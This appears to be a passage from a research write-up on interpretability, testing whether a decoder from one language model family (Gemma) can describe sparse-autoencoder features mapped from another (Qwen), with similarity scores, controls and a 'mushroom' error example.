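Some of these problems would ease with a small source model and a larger decoder. A map to a larger space doesn't have to discard dimensions, and a larger decoder might express more of what it receives. A 1.7B decoder has probably learned fewer facts than the 8B and 30B models, so its own knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak correlations. A larger decoder could have the same trouble expressing what is specific to the source model, and would also have more facts of its own to substitute.

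The third row of the table does cover the small-to-large direction. A ridge map from the 1.7B model's state recovered 0.437 and 0.500 of the variance in the larger models' states. Adding a neural network made the map more flexible but raised these fractions only to 0.465 and 0.512.

### From Qwen to Gemma

A forum experiment from June 2026 used a larger decoder from a different family. It was prompted by an observation by Lin and Chanin (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave one of these decoders the directions of single sparse-autoencoder features instead of complete hidden states. The decoder sometimes wrote passable descriptions of the features, and they say they have no idea why.

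The forum experiment used 45 such features from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, on subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine. A ridge regression mapped each direction to layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B, where Gemma's decoder described it. For comparison, Qwen's decoder described the original direction. A small embedding model then measured how similar the two descriptions were.

Descriptions from these decoders share a format, so any two of them look somewhat alike. The control was therefore the average similarity between Gemma's description of a feature and Qwen's descriptions of all the other features. (The post's summary refers to random directions instead, but its method section defines the score this way.) The cosine similarity between Gemma's and Qwen's descriptions of the same feature was 0.163 higher than this control, with a 95% interval of 0.118 to 0.207. Mixing an average Gemma state into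 the mapped direction, to make it more like a normal hidden state, raised the difference to 0.209.

So Gemma's decoder recovered roughly what the feature was about from the mapped direction, which is a decent result for a map fitted on about 800 sentences. But the subjects were as far apart as war and cooking, so a decoder that recovers only the broad topic will score well.

The measure can miss errors in the details of a description. For a feature labelled "food and recipes", Qwen's decoder described food preparation, but Gemma's decoder described the preparation of mushrooms. Someone with only Gemma's description would wrongly conclude that Qwen has a mushroom feature. The map may have shifted the direction towards mushrooms, or the decoder may have added a typical example. Sending a Gemma food feature straight to Gemma's decoder, without the map, would help distinguish these causes. If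 mushrooms appeared again, the map probably didn't cause the error.
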